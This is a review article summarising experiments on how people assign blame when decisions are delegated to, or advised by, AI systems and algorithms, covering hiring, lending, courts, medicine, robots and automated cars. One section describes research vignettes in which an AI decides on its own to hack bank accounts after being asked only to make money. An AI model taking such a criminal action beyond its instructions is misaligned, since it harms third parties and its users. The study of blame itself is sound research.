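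Delegators gained some protection from all three intermediaries, including the human one, so these results give them no clear reason to prefer a machine. With the AI, however, responsibility disappeared instead of moving to someone else, which is close to Danaher's retribution gap.

Programmers of the AI chose unequal divisions more often than programmers of the rule-based algorithm. Chevrier and Teixeira describe this as exploiting moral wiggle room, meaning ambiguity that lets people act selfishly while still seeing themselves as fair. Unlike someone who writes a fixed rule, an AI's programmer can attribute an unfair result to the part of the system they don't control. So the people who build opaque systems may have the strongest incentive to use them.

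It is unclear how much the delegator benefits. Among Leib and colleagues' evaluators, a small shift in perceived responsibility produced no shift in punishment. Chevrier has also described the work differently since then. On Université Côte d'Azur's *Mathieu Chevrier* page, he writes that people may see the user of an AI as more responsible than the user of a rule-based algorithm, depending on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that people do not hold the AI's delegator responsible. The question in the paper's subtitle is whether blame shifts to the programmer, but in a version listed on the *Mathieu Chevrier* page of RePEc, an index of economics research, it is whether blame shifts to the user.

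### Newer tests with money at stake

Two recent experiments moved the question into finance, where customers already deal with automated decisions.

*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) reports an experiment in which an investor entrusted a risky financial decision to an agent, who could make it alone or use an algorithm. The investor could then reward or penalise the agent. Some investors decided this before they knew how the investment had turned out, and others decided afterwards.

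Investors who knew the result judged the agent by it, whether the agent or the algorithm had made the decision. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and it can occur even when luck played a large part in the result. It fits the large gap between success and failure in the puzzle experiment. The algorithm did not completely shield the agent from blame, because complete protection would have weakened the link between a bad result and a lower reward.

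Agents also relied equally on the algorithm whether investors set rewards before or after learning the result. If agents had seen the algorithm as protection against blame for losses, they should have used it more when investors would know about them.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, uses a modified trust game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. The players were lenders and borrowers, and borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision than when the lender had made it personally. Repayment fell more when the delegate was an algorithm than when it was a person, even though the researchers held the financial incentives constant.

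Borrowers said they behaved this way because the lender had put in little effort and had not been very involved. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, even though borrowers repaid less when the delegate was an algorithm.

Making a loan is a helpful act, so the experiment measures lost credit, not reduced blame. Argenton and colleagues found a similar loss when a human delegate made a fair choice, but the evaluators in the puzzle experiment did not give successful delegators less credit. The borrowers' explanation still suggests how moral cover could work. If automation makes a lender seem less involved in granting a loan, it may also make her seem less involved in refusing one. She would then have a motive to automate refusals and approve loans in person, which is close to Machiavelli's advice to princes.

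### Why the results differ

*We and It*, a review of more than 110 experiments on how people interact with machines, lists task context among the factors that affect whether people accept automated decisions. The experiments on punishment differ in their tasks, but also in who the judges were and what they knew.

In the puzzle experiment, every evaluator had also been a potential delegator and had seen the chart of the delegate's errors, so they knew that the algorithm failed about as often as the students did. People judging a manager who used software to choose whom to dismiss seldom know how its accuracy compares with a person's. They may see using it as prudent if they think it is more accurate, or careless if they think it is less accurate. Feier and colleagues anticipated that delegating to a machine could lead to either leniency or extra punishment. Beliefs about accuracy are unlikely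 to be the whole explanation, though, because Gogoll and Uhl found that neither trust nor perceived usefulness accounted for their observers' disapproval.

The type of task might affect how people judge delegation to a machine. Gogoll and Uhl used a purely mathematical task, and the later experiment used visual puzzles. Gogoll and Uhl's observers were critical of delegating to a machine, although people who expect machines to be good at arithmetic should find it sensible. Perhaps, like the borrowers, they disliked the lack of personal effort. This is a guess, because no experiment has yet compared the two tasks under otherwise identical conditions.

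Gogoll and Uhl's observers had no stake in the outcome, whereas the evaluators in the puzzle experiment and the investors in the finance experiment were judging someone who had affected their own money. A person who has just missed a bonus may care mainly about the bonus, while an observer with no stake has more reason to ask whether the delegator behaved properly, and may object to the use of a machine in itself. In the puzzle experiment, each evaluator had also just faced the same choice as the person they were judging. Slightly more students had chosen the machine than the human delegate, and those who chose the machine may have been kinder to others who did the same.

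A wrong puzzle answer is an accident, while an unequal split is a choice that usually benefits someone. The layoffs example involves both kinds of wrong. The manager's decision to dismiss ten people resembles the unequal split, and the program's failure to account for sick leave resembles the wrong answer. Observers could excuse her for the error because a machine made it and still blame her fully for deciding to cut ten jobs.

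## Does following AI advice excuse a harmful choice?

Many managers who use software to choose whom to dismiss make the final decision themselves. The program produces a list, and a person approves, changes or rejects it. Human managers also often keep final authority when AI assists with hiring and promotion, according to *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025). Meta described the same arrangement when it responded to the layoffs lawsuit by saying that people made the decisions.

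Someone who takes a program's advice, unlike someone who delegates to it, still makes the final choice and can refuse to do harm. She therefore seems to have a weaker excuse than the Zurich dictator who let someone else choose the split. Under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula, an advisor could bear some of the responsibility, but only to the extent that the advice made the harmful choice more likely.

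In practice, following an algorithm's advice can be hard to tell apart from delegating the decision to it. A manager who signs the algorithm's list without reading it could reject it but does not, and an outsider who sees only her signature cannot know how much thought she gave it.

Blunden (2019) found that people penalised someone who handed them a decision more than someone who asked for their advice, and that those making the request did not expect this. A manager who delegates to a program avoids that penalty.

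### Punishment after selfish advice

Leib and colleagues used real advice in a game where people could keep 100 points or give 40 of them to a charity, and evaluators could pay to punish those who kept all 100. They asked 51 people to write two texts each, one urging the selfish choice and one urging the generous choice, and gave GPT-4 comparable instructions. A human advisor could earn £2 if a decision-maker read the text and followed it. Sixty other people then chose, some after reading one of these texts and some without advice.

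The "generous" option was only relatively generous, since it still gave the decision-maker 60 points. But evaluators did see the other option as selfish. When Leib and colleagues later asked 200 of them to rate both options from 0 (selfish) to 100 (prosocial), the selfish option averaged 20.5 and the generous one 76.7.

Out of a maximum of 20 points, the evaluators spent these amounts, on average, on punishing people who had made the selfish choice:

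| Advice the decision-maker had read | Points spent on punishment | Change from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | −1.06 |
| Selfish, from GPT-4 | 4.33 | −1.08 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 | +0.80 |
| Generous, from GPT-4 | 6.03 | +0.62 |

Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or from GPT-4. Ignoring generous advice increased punishment by about an eighth. Leib and colleagues had predicted both changes, reasoning that people see an act as less intentional when someone encouraged it and more intentional when the decision-maker did it despite advice against it.

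Selfish advice reduced the punishment of a selfish decision-maker by only about 3 points, or 13 pence out of £4. The selfish choice also remained more profitable after punishment. Among people who received no advice, those who chose selfishly kept about 84 points on average, compared with about 54 for those who chose generously.

Leib and colleagues expected selfish advice from a person to protect the decision-maker more than the same advice from an AI, because evaluators would see the human advisor as more responsible. They recruited enough evaluators for a 91 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference. The difference they found was 0.02 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.34 to 0.30. Even a difference at the edge of that range would be worth only about 4 pence to the decision-maker, and would be less than a third of the reduction that human advice produced.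 Their result is much stronger evidence than that from the smaller puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues that people and machines protect decision-makers equally.

Some of the protection may be a general reward for following advice. Evaluators spent about 2.2 points punishing people who were generous after ignoring selfish advice, and about 1.7 punishing people who were generous after following generous advice. Following advice reduced punishment by 0.5 points for generous people and 1.8 for selfish people, a statistically significant difference. Leib and colleagues conclude that evaluators were doing more than rewarding obedience. But the percentage reductions are closer, at 22 percent for generous people and 29 percent for selfish people, so obedience may explain more of the result than the difference in points suggests.

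Managers may also value obedience to AI for its own sake. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment in which people who did not follow AI advice received lower bonuses, even though they had worked harder and made better decisions.

### Why responsibility and punishment came apart

Punishment was equal, but evaluators held people who followed selfish advice about 2 points out of 100 more responsible when the advice came from the AI. The gap was in the same direction for generous choices, at 2.6 points. *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) also found that people see human advisors as more responsible than algorithmic ones, which makes the small gap less likely to be a fluke.

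Other ratings support Leib and colleagues' suggestion that this gap was too small to affect punishment. Evaluators placed about 22 points more responsibility on the advisor, and spent about 1.9 points less on punishment, when selfish decision-makers had followed selfish human advice than when they had ignored generous human advice. At that rate, a 2-point gap in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, well within the confidence interval.

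Leib and colleagues let evaluators punish only the decision-maker because the researchers wanted to compare advised choices with unadvised ones and because it is unclear what it would mean to fine an AI. In a follow-up survey, 34 percent of the participants who correctly predicted the punishment results said punishment should focus on the decision-maker.

### Evaluators who never read the advice

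The evaluators knew whether the advice was selfish or generous and whether a person or an AI had written it, but they did not see the text. Leib and colleagues withheld it because any difference in punishment might otherwise have come from GPT-4's style or arguments rather than from its being an AI.

The evaluators did not read the advice, which makes the comparison cleaner but less like real life, where people accused of harm can show others the advice they followed. A persuasive argument for keeping the money might be a better excuse than a clumsy one, so AI advice might protect decision-makers from blame more than human advice if AI systems write more persuasively than most people. It could also protect them less, if readers find the text obviously manipulative and think the decision-maker should have seen through it. Leib and colleagues have published all the texts, so other researchers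 could repeat the experiment and let evaluators read them.

The description of the AI may matter too. Evaluators read that it produced text by predicting the next word, "similar to predictive text on smartphones", which does not make it sound like an authority. People who rely on AI systems at work may think of them quite differently.

A bigger limitation for the layoffs example is that the advice contained no useful information. The decision-maker already knew what each option would pay and to whom, so an advisor could only encourage her. A program that ranks employees supposedly tells the manager something she does not know. If it is wrong, she can say that she believed it, an excuse nobody in the charity game had.

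### Judges who follow a risk score

Courts in several American states use algorithms that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Legal scholars have worried that the algorithms give judges an easy way to avoid blame. A judge who releases someone with a low risk score can point to the score if that person commits another crime, while a judge who overrules a high score has to explain why.

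Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested how algorithmic advice affects the blame the public assigns to a judge. In the vignette, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation, and the driver later kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who had either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to send the driver to prison. About 2,800 Americans in two samples rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

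The judge who followed the algorithm received more blame than the judge who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale (about 0.8 points). The judge who rejected the algorithm's advice received about 6 percent more. Participants responded similarly to the probation officer's advice, and Ozer and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the sources. Participants blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

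These effects were small, with Cohen's d between 0.16 and 0.28. In a second experiment with 1,423 new participants, they were even smaller and no longer statistically significant. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the algorithm did not protect the judge, but only weak evidence that it harmed the judge's standing.

Ozer and colleagues suggest that people see a judge who follows an algorithm as neglecting a duty. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to say that the judge should have relied on personal judgement when the judge had followed the algorithm, and those who said so assigned more blame. This belief accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but the explanation is tentative because the extra blame was less than 3 percent of the scale.

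Participants' own attitudes mattered more when the judge had rejected the advice. Those who trusted experts most blamed that judge about a third more than those who trusted experts least. People who are sceptical of experts may have thought it sensible to overrule the algorithm.

Several differences could explain why advice helped the selfish decision-makers but not the judge. A judge, unlike a player in an online game, has a professional duty to weigh the case. Leib and colleagues' evaluators also saw every combination of advice and behaviour, and before each punishment they had to answer questions about what the advice was and who had written it. This may have made them treat the advice as more important, whereas Ozer and colleagues' participants each read only one story. However, an algorithm did not protect people more than a human advisor did in either experiment.

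### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

Jurors seem to judge doctors less harshly for following an AI's advice than for overruling it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked Americans to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

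Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. Grouping the results of both experiments by the dose that the doctor gave shows how much the AI's agreement was worth:

| Dose given | 2020, AI agreed | 2020, AI disagreed | 2023, AI agreed | 2023, AI disagreed |
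|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Five times larger | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 but only 0.4 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues also found that German adults and German hospital doctors thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it.

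Neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so the ratings cannot show whether following the AI reduces blame or overruling it increases blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that did include that comparison, in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Slightly over 56 percent sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50 percent did when the AI had also missed the bleed. The jurors were spread over five conditions, so chance could explain that gap. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient. This suggests that most of the difference in blame between following and overruling an AI is extra blame for overruling it.

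The AI's agreement helped the radiologist more when jurors knew how often its all-clear was wrong, and only a third of those jurors sided with the patient. Knowing that the AI often made the same mistake may have made the radiologist's mistake easier to forgive.

### Choosing whom to dismiss

If people expect software to protect them from blame, they should use it more for dismissals than for promotions. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, tested this with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany. Participants imagined being an executive who had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. Some read that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, and others that it would dismiss those who scored below one. They then chose whether to make the predictions themselves or use an algorithm's. The researchers call the algorithm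 a decision support system, but participants who chose it made none of the predictions, which is closer to delegation than to advice.

Twenty-five percent used the algorithm for dismissals and 21 percent for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). When Maasland and Weißmüller adjusted for how much participants trusted human and machine forecasts, the difference reversed direction but was still not significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, since detecting a real gap of 4 percentage points would take about 1,400 people in each group.

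Seeing the algorithm make mistakes had a clearer effect. About 15 percent of participants who first watched it make ten practice predictions used it, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. Its errors were about as large as the participants' own. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that people's aversion to algorithms outweighs their wish to avoid blame.

However, their participants had little blame to avoid. The engineers were fictional, nobody judged the participants' choices, and accurate predictions improved their chances of winning a gift voucher. The experiment can show whether people dislike choosing whom to dismiss, but it provides little evidence about what managers do when they expect to be held accountable for the choice.

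## Is a machine blamed less than a person for the same harm?

Most experiments on delegation and advice measure how people judge the human who used a machine. Moral psychologists have also studied how people judge the machine, usually by comparing reactions to vignettes in which either a person or a machine causes the same harm.

The answer depends on the harm. People are usually less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, but they may blame a robot more than a person for failing to act in an emergency.

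### A biased algorithm and a biased recruiter

Amazon built a program to rate job applicants, and it marked down résumés that included phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) presents eight studies based on the case. In the main vignette, an audit finds that a software firm hires almost no women because the first stage of its screening rates women lower than men. Some participants read that an AI system gave the ratings, and others read that a human resources specialist did.

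In one study, 770 Americans rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. On a scale from 0 to 100, their outrage averaged 61.1 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the specialist (d = 0.42). The researchers first recruited 240 participants, found a gap that was not significant (p = 0.098) and then recruited more. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result raises the risk of a false positive, but the final result was too strong for that to explain it.

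Bigman and colleagues found the same gap in five more experiments on race, age and gender discrimination. Its size varied from d = 0.80 in a sample of 122 to d = 0.26 in a British sample of 1,503 that roughly matched the population. Small samples often exaggerate effects, so the British figure is probably the better estimate.

The gap also appeared among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms (d = 0.34). Those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by the person, while those who said they knew little showed no difference. Ignorance about algorithms is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

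### Outrage at the company

All these ratings concern the discriminatory acts. An organisation deciding whether to automate would care more about what people think of the organisation, and the results on that are much less consistent.

In a study of 458 Americans, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company twice, first when participants knew only who screened the applications and again after they learned of the discrimination:

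| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm screened | Specialist screened |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After learning of the discrimination | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Increase | 40.9 | 48.7 |

The discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible (interaction test, p = 0.013), which Bigman and colleagues treat as support for their theory. But the company that used the algorithm started out less popular and ended up with slightly more outrage, though that final difference could be chance (p = 0.14). Using the algorithm therefore did not improve the company's final reputation. The researchers note that asking about outrage before the discrimination may have affected the second answer, because people who had already objected to the algorithm may have wanted to be consistent.

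In another study, using an algorithm reduced blame somewhat. Each participant compared two companies with equally few women, one that used an algorithm and one that used a specialist. Their average rating of how much the company deserved blame, punishment and anger was 54.4 for the company with the algorithm and 59.7 for the one with the specialist. The difference would probably be less noticeable to someone reading about a single scandal. Other participants read about two companies that hired unusually many women, and they gave the one with the algorithm about 9 points less praise. This resembles Argenton and colleagues' finding that delegating a fair choice reduces the credit the delegator gets.

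The Norwegian technology workers were about equally likely to want the company to apologise, investigate itself and hire more women whether an algorithm or a person had caused the harm. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Using an algorithm helped the company most when the question was about legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men in the United States and Canada that rejected applicants were suing for intentional discrimination under Title VII, the American law against employment discrimination. The men rated the company's liability at an average of 49.1 out of 100 when an algorithm had given the ratings and 66.6 when a specialist had (d = 0.61). That is a large drop, but the vignette explained that this type of claim requires discriminatory intent, and the participants had just rated how prejudiced the algorithm or specialist was. Some discrimination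 claims under American law do not require intent, and the experiment did not test whether an algorithm would help a company defend itself against those.

### Robots that choose whom to save

A different pattern appears in sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save several people only by causing the death of one. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge humans and robots in such a dilemma. In its two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, the agent could sacrifice one person to save four, or do nothing.

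Participants found sacrificing someone to save four people more acceptable for a robot than for a person, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot did it. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, they blamed humans considerably more for acting than for refraining, but blamed robots almost as much for refraining as for acting. As a result, a robot that let the four people die was blamed more than a human who did the same. In three more studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz found that people even blamed robots more for inaction than for action. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese participants in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*.

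The pattern for humans was different in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Magar and Scheutz, where a human drone pilot or an artificial agent could launch a strike on a terrorist and risk a child's life, or cancel it and risk an attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that people held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents similarly for both. People may see a pilot who cancels a strike as defying the chain of command, and may not think of software as part of one.

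In both dilemmas, blame of the human depended heavily on the choice made, while blame of the machine varied less. Whether people blame the machine more or less than the human depends partly on which choice they are asked about, so an experiment that tests only one choice could find either result.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescue dilemmas in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants judged a robot more positively when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident.

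### The same crime with the roles swapped

In these comparisons, the person or machine is usually the main actor. The bank-hacking experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* involve a person and an AI together, which makes it possible to compare them in each role. In one story, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it obeys. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. The researchers then rewrote both stories so that the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

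| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack bank accounts | 86.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacked the accounts as told | 86.5 | 47.4 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.3 |
| Chose to hack the accounts | 93.8 | 73.7 |

The human received 20 to 39 points more blame in every role. Some of the gap may come from differences between the samples, since the researchers recruited participants for the original and rewritten stories at different times.

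The gap was largest when the human or AI was following orders, and smallest when the AI chose the crime on its own. The researchers suggest that people see a human who carries out a criminal instruction as free to refuse, but see an AI as under the instructor's control.

In that case the AI was also blamed more than the user who had asked it for money, at 73.7 against 49.7. But the user and the AI had done different things, so this comparison doesn't show that people blame machines more than humans for the same act. A human who did what the AI did was blamed more than the AI, at about 94.

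Stuart and Kneer (2021) described the same agricultural decision as made by a human, a group or a robot. The bank-hacking paper says they found less blame for the robot, while Nguyen and colleagues say blame was relatively similar for all three. Both summaries could be fair if the difference was small.

### Motives and minds

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less outraged by a biased algorithm because they do not think it is prejudiced. In the study of 770 Americans, participants rated the algorithm as less sexist than the specialist, at 59.4 against 74.7. When the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the gap in outrage disappeared. This method, called mediation analysis, cannot prove that one judgement caused the other. Participants also rated the motive immediately before their outrage, which may have led them to connect the two.

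To test the cause directly, Bigman and colleagues ran a study with 783 participants that varied what people were told about the algorithm's programmers. One group read that the programmers worked for a company known for being hostile to women, and another that they worked for an egalitarian company run by women. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.83 with the sexist programmers, 4.96 with the egalitarian ones, and 5.52 when the story did not mention the programmers. It averaged 5.85 when a human had discriminated, so the algorithm with sexist programmers provoked about as much outrage as a person did. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been reacting to the sexist company itself, regardless of the motives they attributed to the algorithm.

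In their second attempt, Bigman and colleagues told 737 participants either that the algorithm was a computing tool or that it was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes. The humanlike description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced (59.8 against 46.4) but had no effect on outrage (51.8 against 52.1). The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive humanlike machines more, which cancelled out the extra outrage. That may be true, but if motive were the main cause of outrage, outrage should still have increased.

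People may not see algorithms as less prejudiced than humans. In four studies with 1,252 participants, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found that people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Perceived motive may still affect blame, but people don't always think a machine's motive is purer than a person's. If people come to expect hiring software to be sexist, a company could lose whatever protection from blame the software gave it.

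A broader explanation is that people see machines as having less of a mind. Research on mind perception usually separates agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. If blame depends on either, people who see more of it in a machine should blame the machine more. A South Korean study found this pattern, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*.

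Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that mock jurors faulted an AI more when they saw more agency or experience in AI. The fault jurors gave the AI in the case correlated weakly with their ratings of the AI systems they used in daily life (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience), and both correlations could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the jurors gave AI the lowest possible score on both questions about feeling. The test was rough, however, because it asked about the jurors' own chatbots and not the AI in the case.

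Some researchers have varied how much of a mind the machine appears to have. Malle and Scheutz changed the robot's appearance, and people judged the more humanlike robot more as they would judge a person. The wording of a vignette can accidentally have a similar effect. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments on good and bad outcomes. When the stories described the robot in mental terms, participants held it more responsible for bad outcomes than for good ones. When the researchers removed those terms and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern reversed for both robots and humans. Writing that a robot "decided" or "wanted" something may therefore create part of the blame that an experiment measures.

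### Norms and the capacity to answer for harm

People may also judge machines by different rules. In support of this, participants in the 2015 experiments thought a robot should sacrifice one person to save four and blamed it when it did not. However, the drone experiments suggest that people can apply the same norms to humans and machines and still blame them to different degrees. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) compared agents that broke a norm with agents that followed one. In its first two studies, breaking the norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. This shows that people care about norms, but it does not explain why they would blame machines less.

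Using a machine for such decisions may itself violate a norm, whatever the machine does. Before Bigman and colleagues' participants learned of any discrimination, they rated the algorithm as a less acceptable screener than the specialist, at 57.4 against 73.4. This objection resembles the disapproval that Gogoll and Uhl observed, and it is directed at the company that chose the algorithm. It could explain why people were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than by the specialist's, but no less outraged at the company.

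The last explanation comes from philosophy. Blaming someone usually involves expecting a response, such as an explanation, an apology or a change of behaviour. If a robot cannot respond in these ways, blaming it is a mistake, which fits Danaher's argument that robots cannot deserve punishment. Many people seem to agree, since most of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors assigned no fault to the AI. Others thought the AI had failed to take proper care, and one wrote that it had "some latitude" of its own.

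This explanation is the hardest to assess. A direct test would vary whether the machine could explain itself, or learn from criticism, while keeping its apparent motives the same. The mock-jury experiment comes closest to such a test, but its jurors stopped blaming the AI because of a legal rule, regardless of what they believed about its capacities.

### Where the rest of the blame goes

Experiments that ask about several parties at once can help to show who, if anyone, gets the blame that a machine escapes.

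Some studies suggest that the people behind the machine escape blame. In an experiment by Shank and DeSanti, summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, participants read about AI failures that had made the news. When the story included a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmers or the users. Similarly, Chevrier and Teixeira found that when an AI made an unequal division, people held neither the delegator nor the programmer responsible. The Korean study found that seeing an AI as humanlike increased blame of the AI and reduced blame of the humans involved, and the paper warns about the use of AI as a "moral scapegoat".

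The bank-hacking experiments show that using an AI protects the user from blame only to a limited extent. Average blame for the user was 86.7 when she ordered the AI to hack accounts and 49.7 when she asked only for money. Most of that difference is probably unrelated to the AI, since the second user had not ordered a crime. A third story gave the AI more freedom by letting it choose both the goal and the method, but the user's blame stayed about the same, at 49.4.

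In one experiment, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user's responsibility but hardly changed their ratings of the AI's. The developer had either ignored a safety test showing that the system could attack banks or not run the test at all, and participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm in both cases. The drop in the user's ratings was significant when she had asked only for money, even though the new story added that she had left the AI unsupervised.

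In another version, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame of the user who had asked only for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Her actions were the same, but there were now two AI components to blame instead of one. A manager who relies on several linked programs might also be blamed less, although nobody has tested this with layoffs.

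Meier and colleagues also found, in their third study, that the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were human or machine. This and the bank-hacking results suggest that people often treat blame as a limited amount to be divided. In the developer experiment, however, participants blamed the AI no less when someone else shared the blame.

The mock jurors disagreed about how separate the AI was from the company that deployed it. In a case about deleted business data, one juror gave the AI 65 percent of the fault and refused to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 percent and said it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

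Once the AI was off the list, jurors who had blamed it raised only the user's share in 31 of 97 responses, only the victim's in 23 and both in 17. In the other 26, the company's share rose by roughly the AI's whole share or more. Some of the increases for users and victims were only in proportion to the fault they had already been given. The user's share rose by more than that in 16 of 95 responses and the victim's in 13. Most jurors therefore did not single out the user or the victim, but most did not simply transfer the AI's fault to the company either. One juror who did transfer it wrote that the AI's "creator should bear the burden".

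People may also judge who should pay separately from who is to blame. Nguyen and colleagues report that Lima and colleagues found people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. A company could therefore face a large bill for harm that people mostly blame on its software.

The law can decide who can be held at fault. From January 2027, Colorado will divide fault for some discriminatory automated decisions between the developer and the deployer, according to how much each contributed. A court there will have to assign the AI's share of the fault to one of them, but someone who reads about the case can still blame the algorithm.

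## When does involving AI leave a person with more blame?

Involving a machine can also leave a person with more blame, but only some of the evidence for this compares people who used a machine with people who did not. Much of it compares the blame a person receives with the blame the machine receives for the same outcome.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, but here blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology instead.

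One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room did not show the water level directly, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also let a pipe clog repeatedly for weeks before it set off the accident. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline attributing it mainly to human error.

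Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a junior pilot had pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

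Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the accidents became public. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, when the operators could see that something was wrong and the system had worked as its designers intended. The layoffs example may meet two of these conditions, since the manager could see the list and the program may have worked as designed when it ignored sick leave.

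Elish's evidence comes from press coverage and official reports on a few accidents, in which the operators did make serious mistakes. It cannot show how much blame they would have received for similar mistakes without automation.

### Drivers and their automated cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) studied blame using stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup who could override the main driver, and either could be a human or a machine. In one version, the main driver was steering correctly and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, both made a mistake, as the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve away.

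When only the backup had made a mistake, participants blamed the backup far more than the main driver, by about 64 points out of 100 in the first study. Whether the backup was a human or a machine made little difference. A driver whose car wrongly overrode her therefore received little blame.

When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied:

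| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Repeat with human–machine pairs | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story presented as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Same news article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last study gives the best estimate for the American public. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 4 points, so the gap is probably real but small. Studies 4 and 5 used the same materials, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably comes from the sample or from chance.

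The gap arose largely because participants blamed the machine less when a human shared control. In the second study, they gave the car or its manufacturer 75.6 points when the car drove alone, 59.5 when a human was the backup, and 48.5 when a human was the main driver. The presence of a human who also made a mistake therefore reduced the blame on the car and its maker, as Elish's account predicts. But a driver who is blamed more than her car is not necessarily blamed more than she would have been in an ordinary car.

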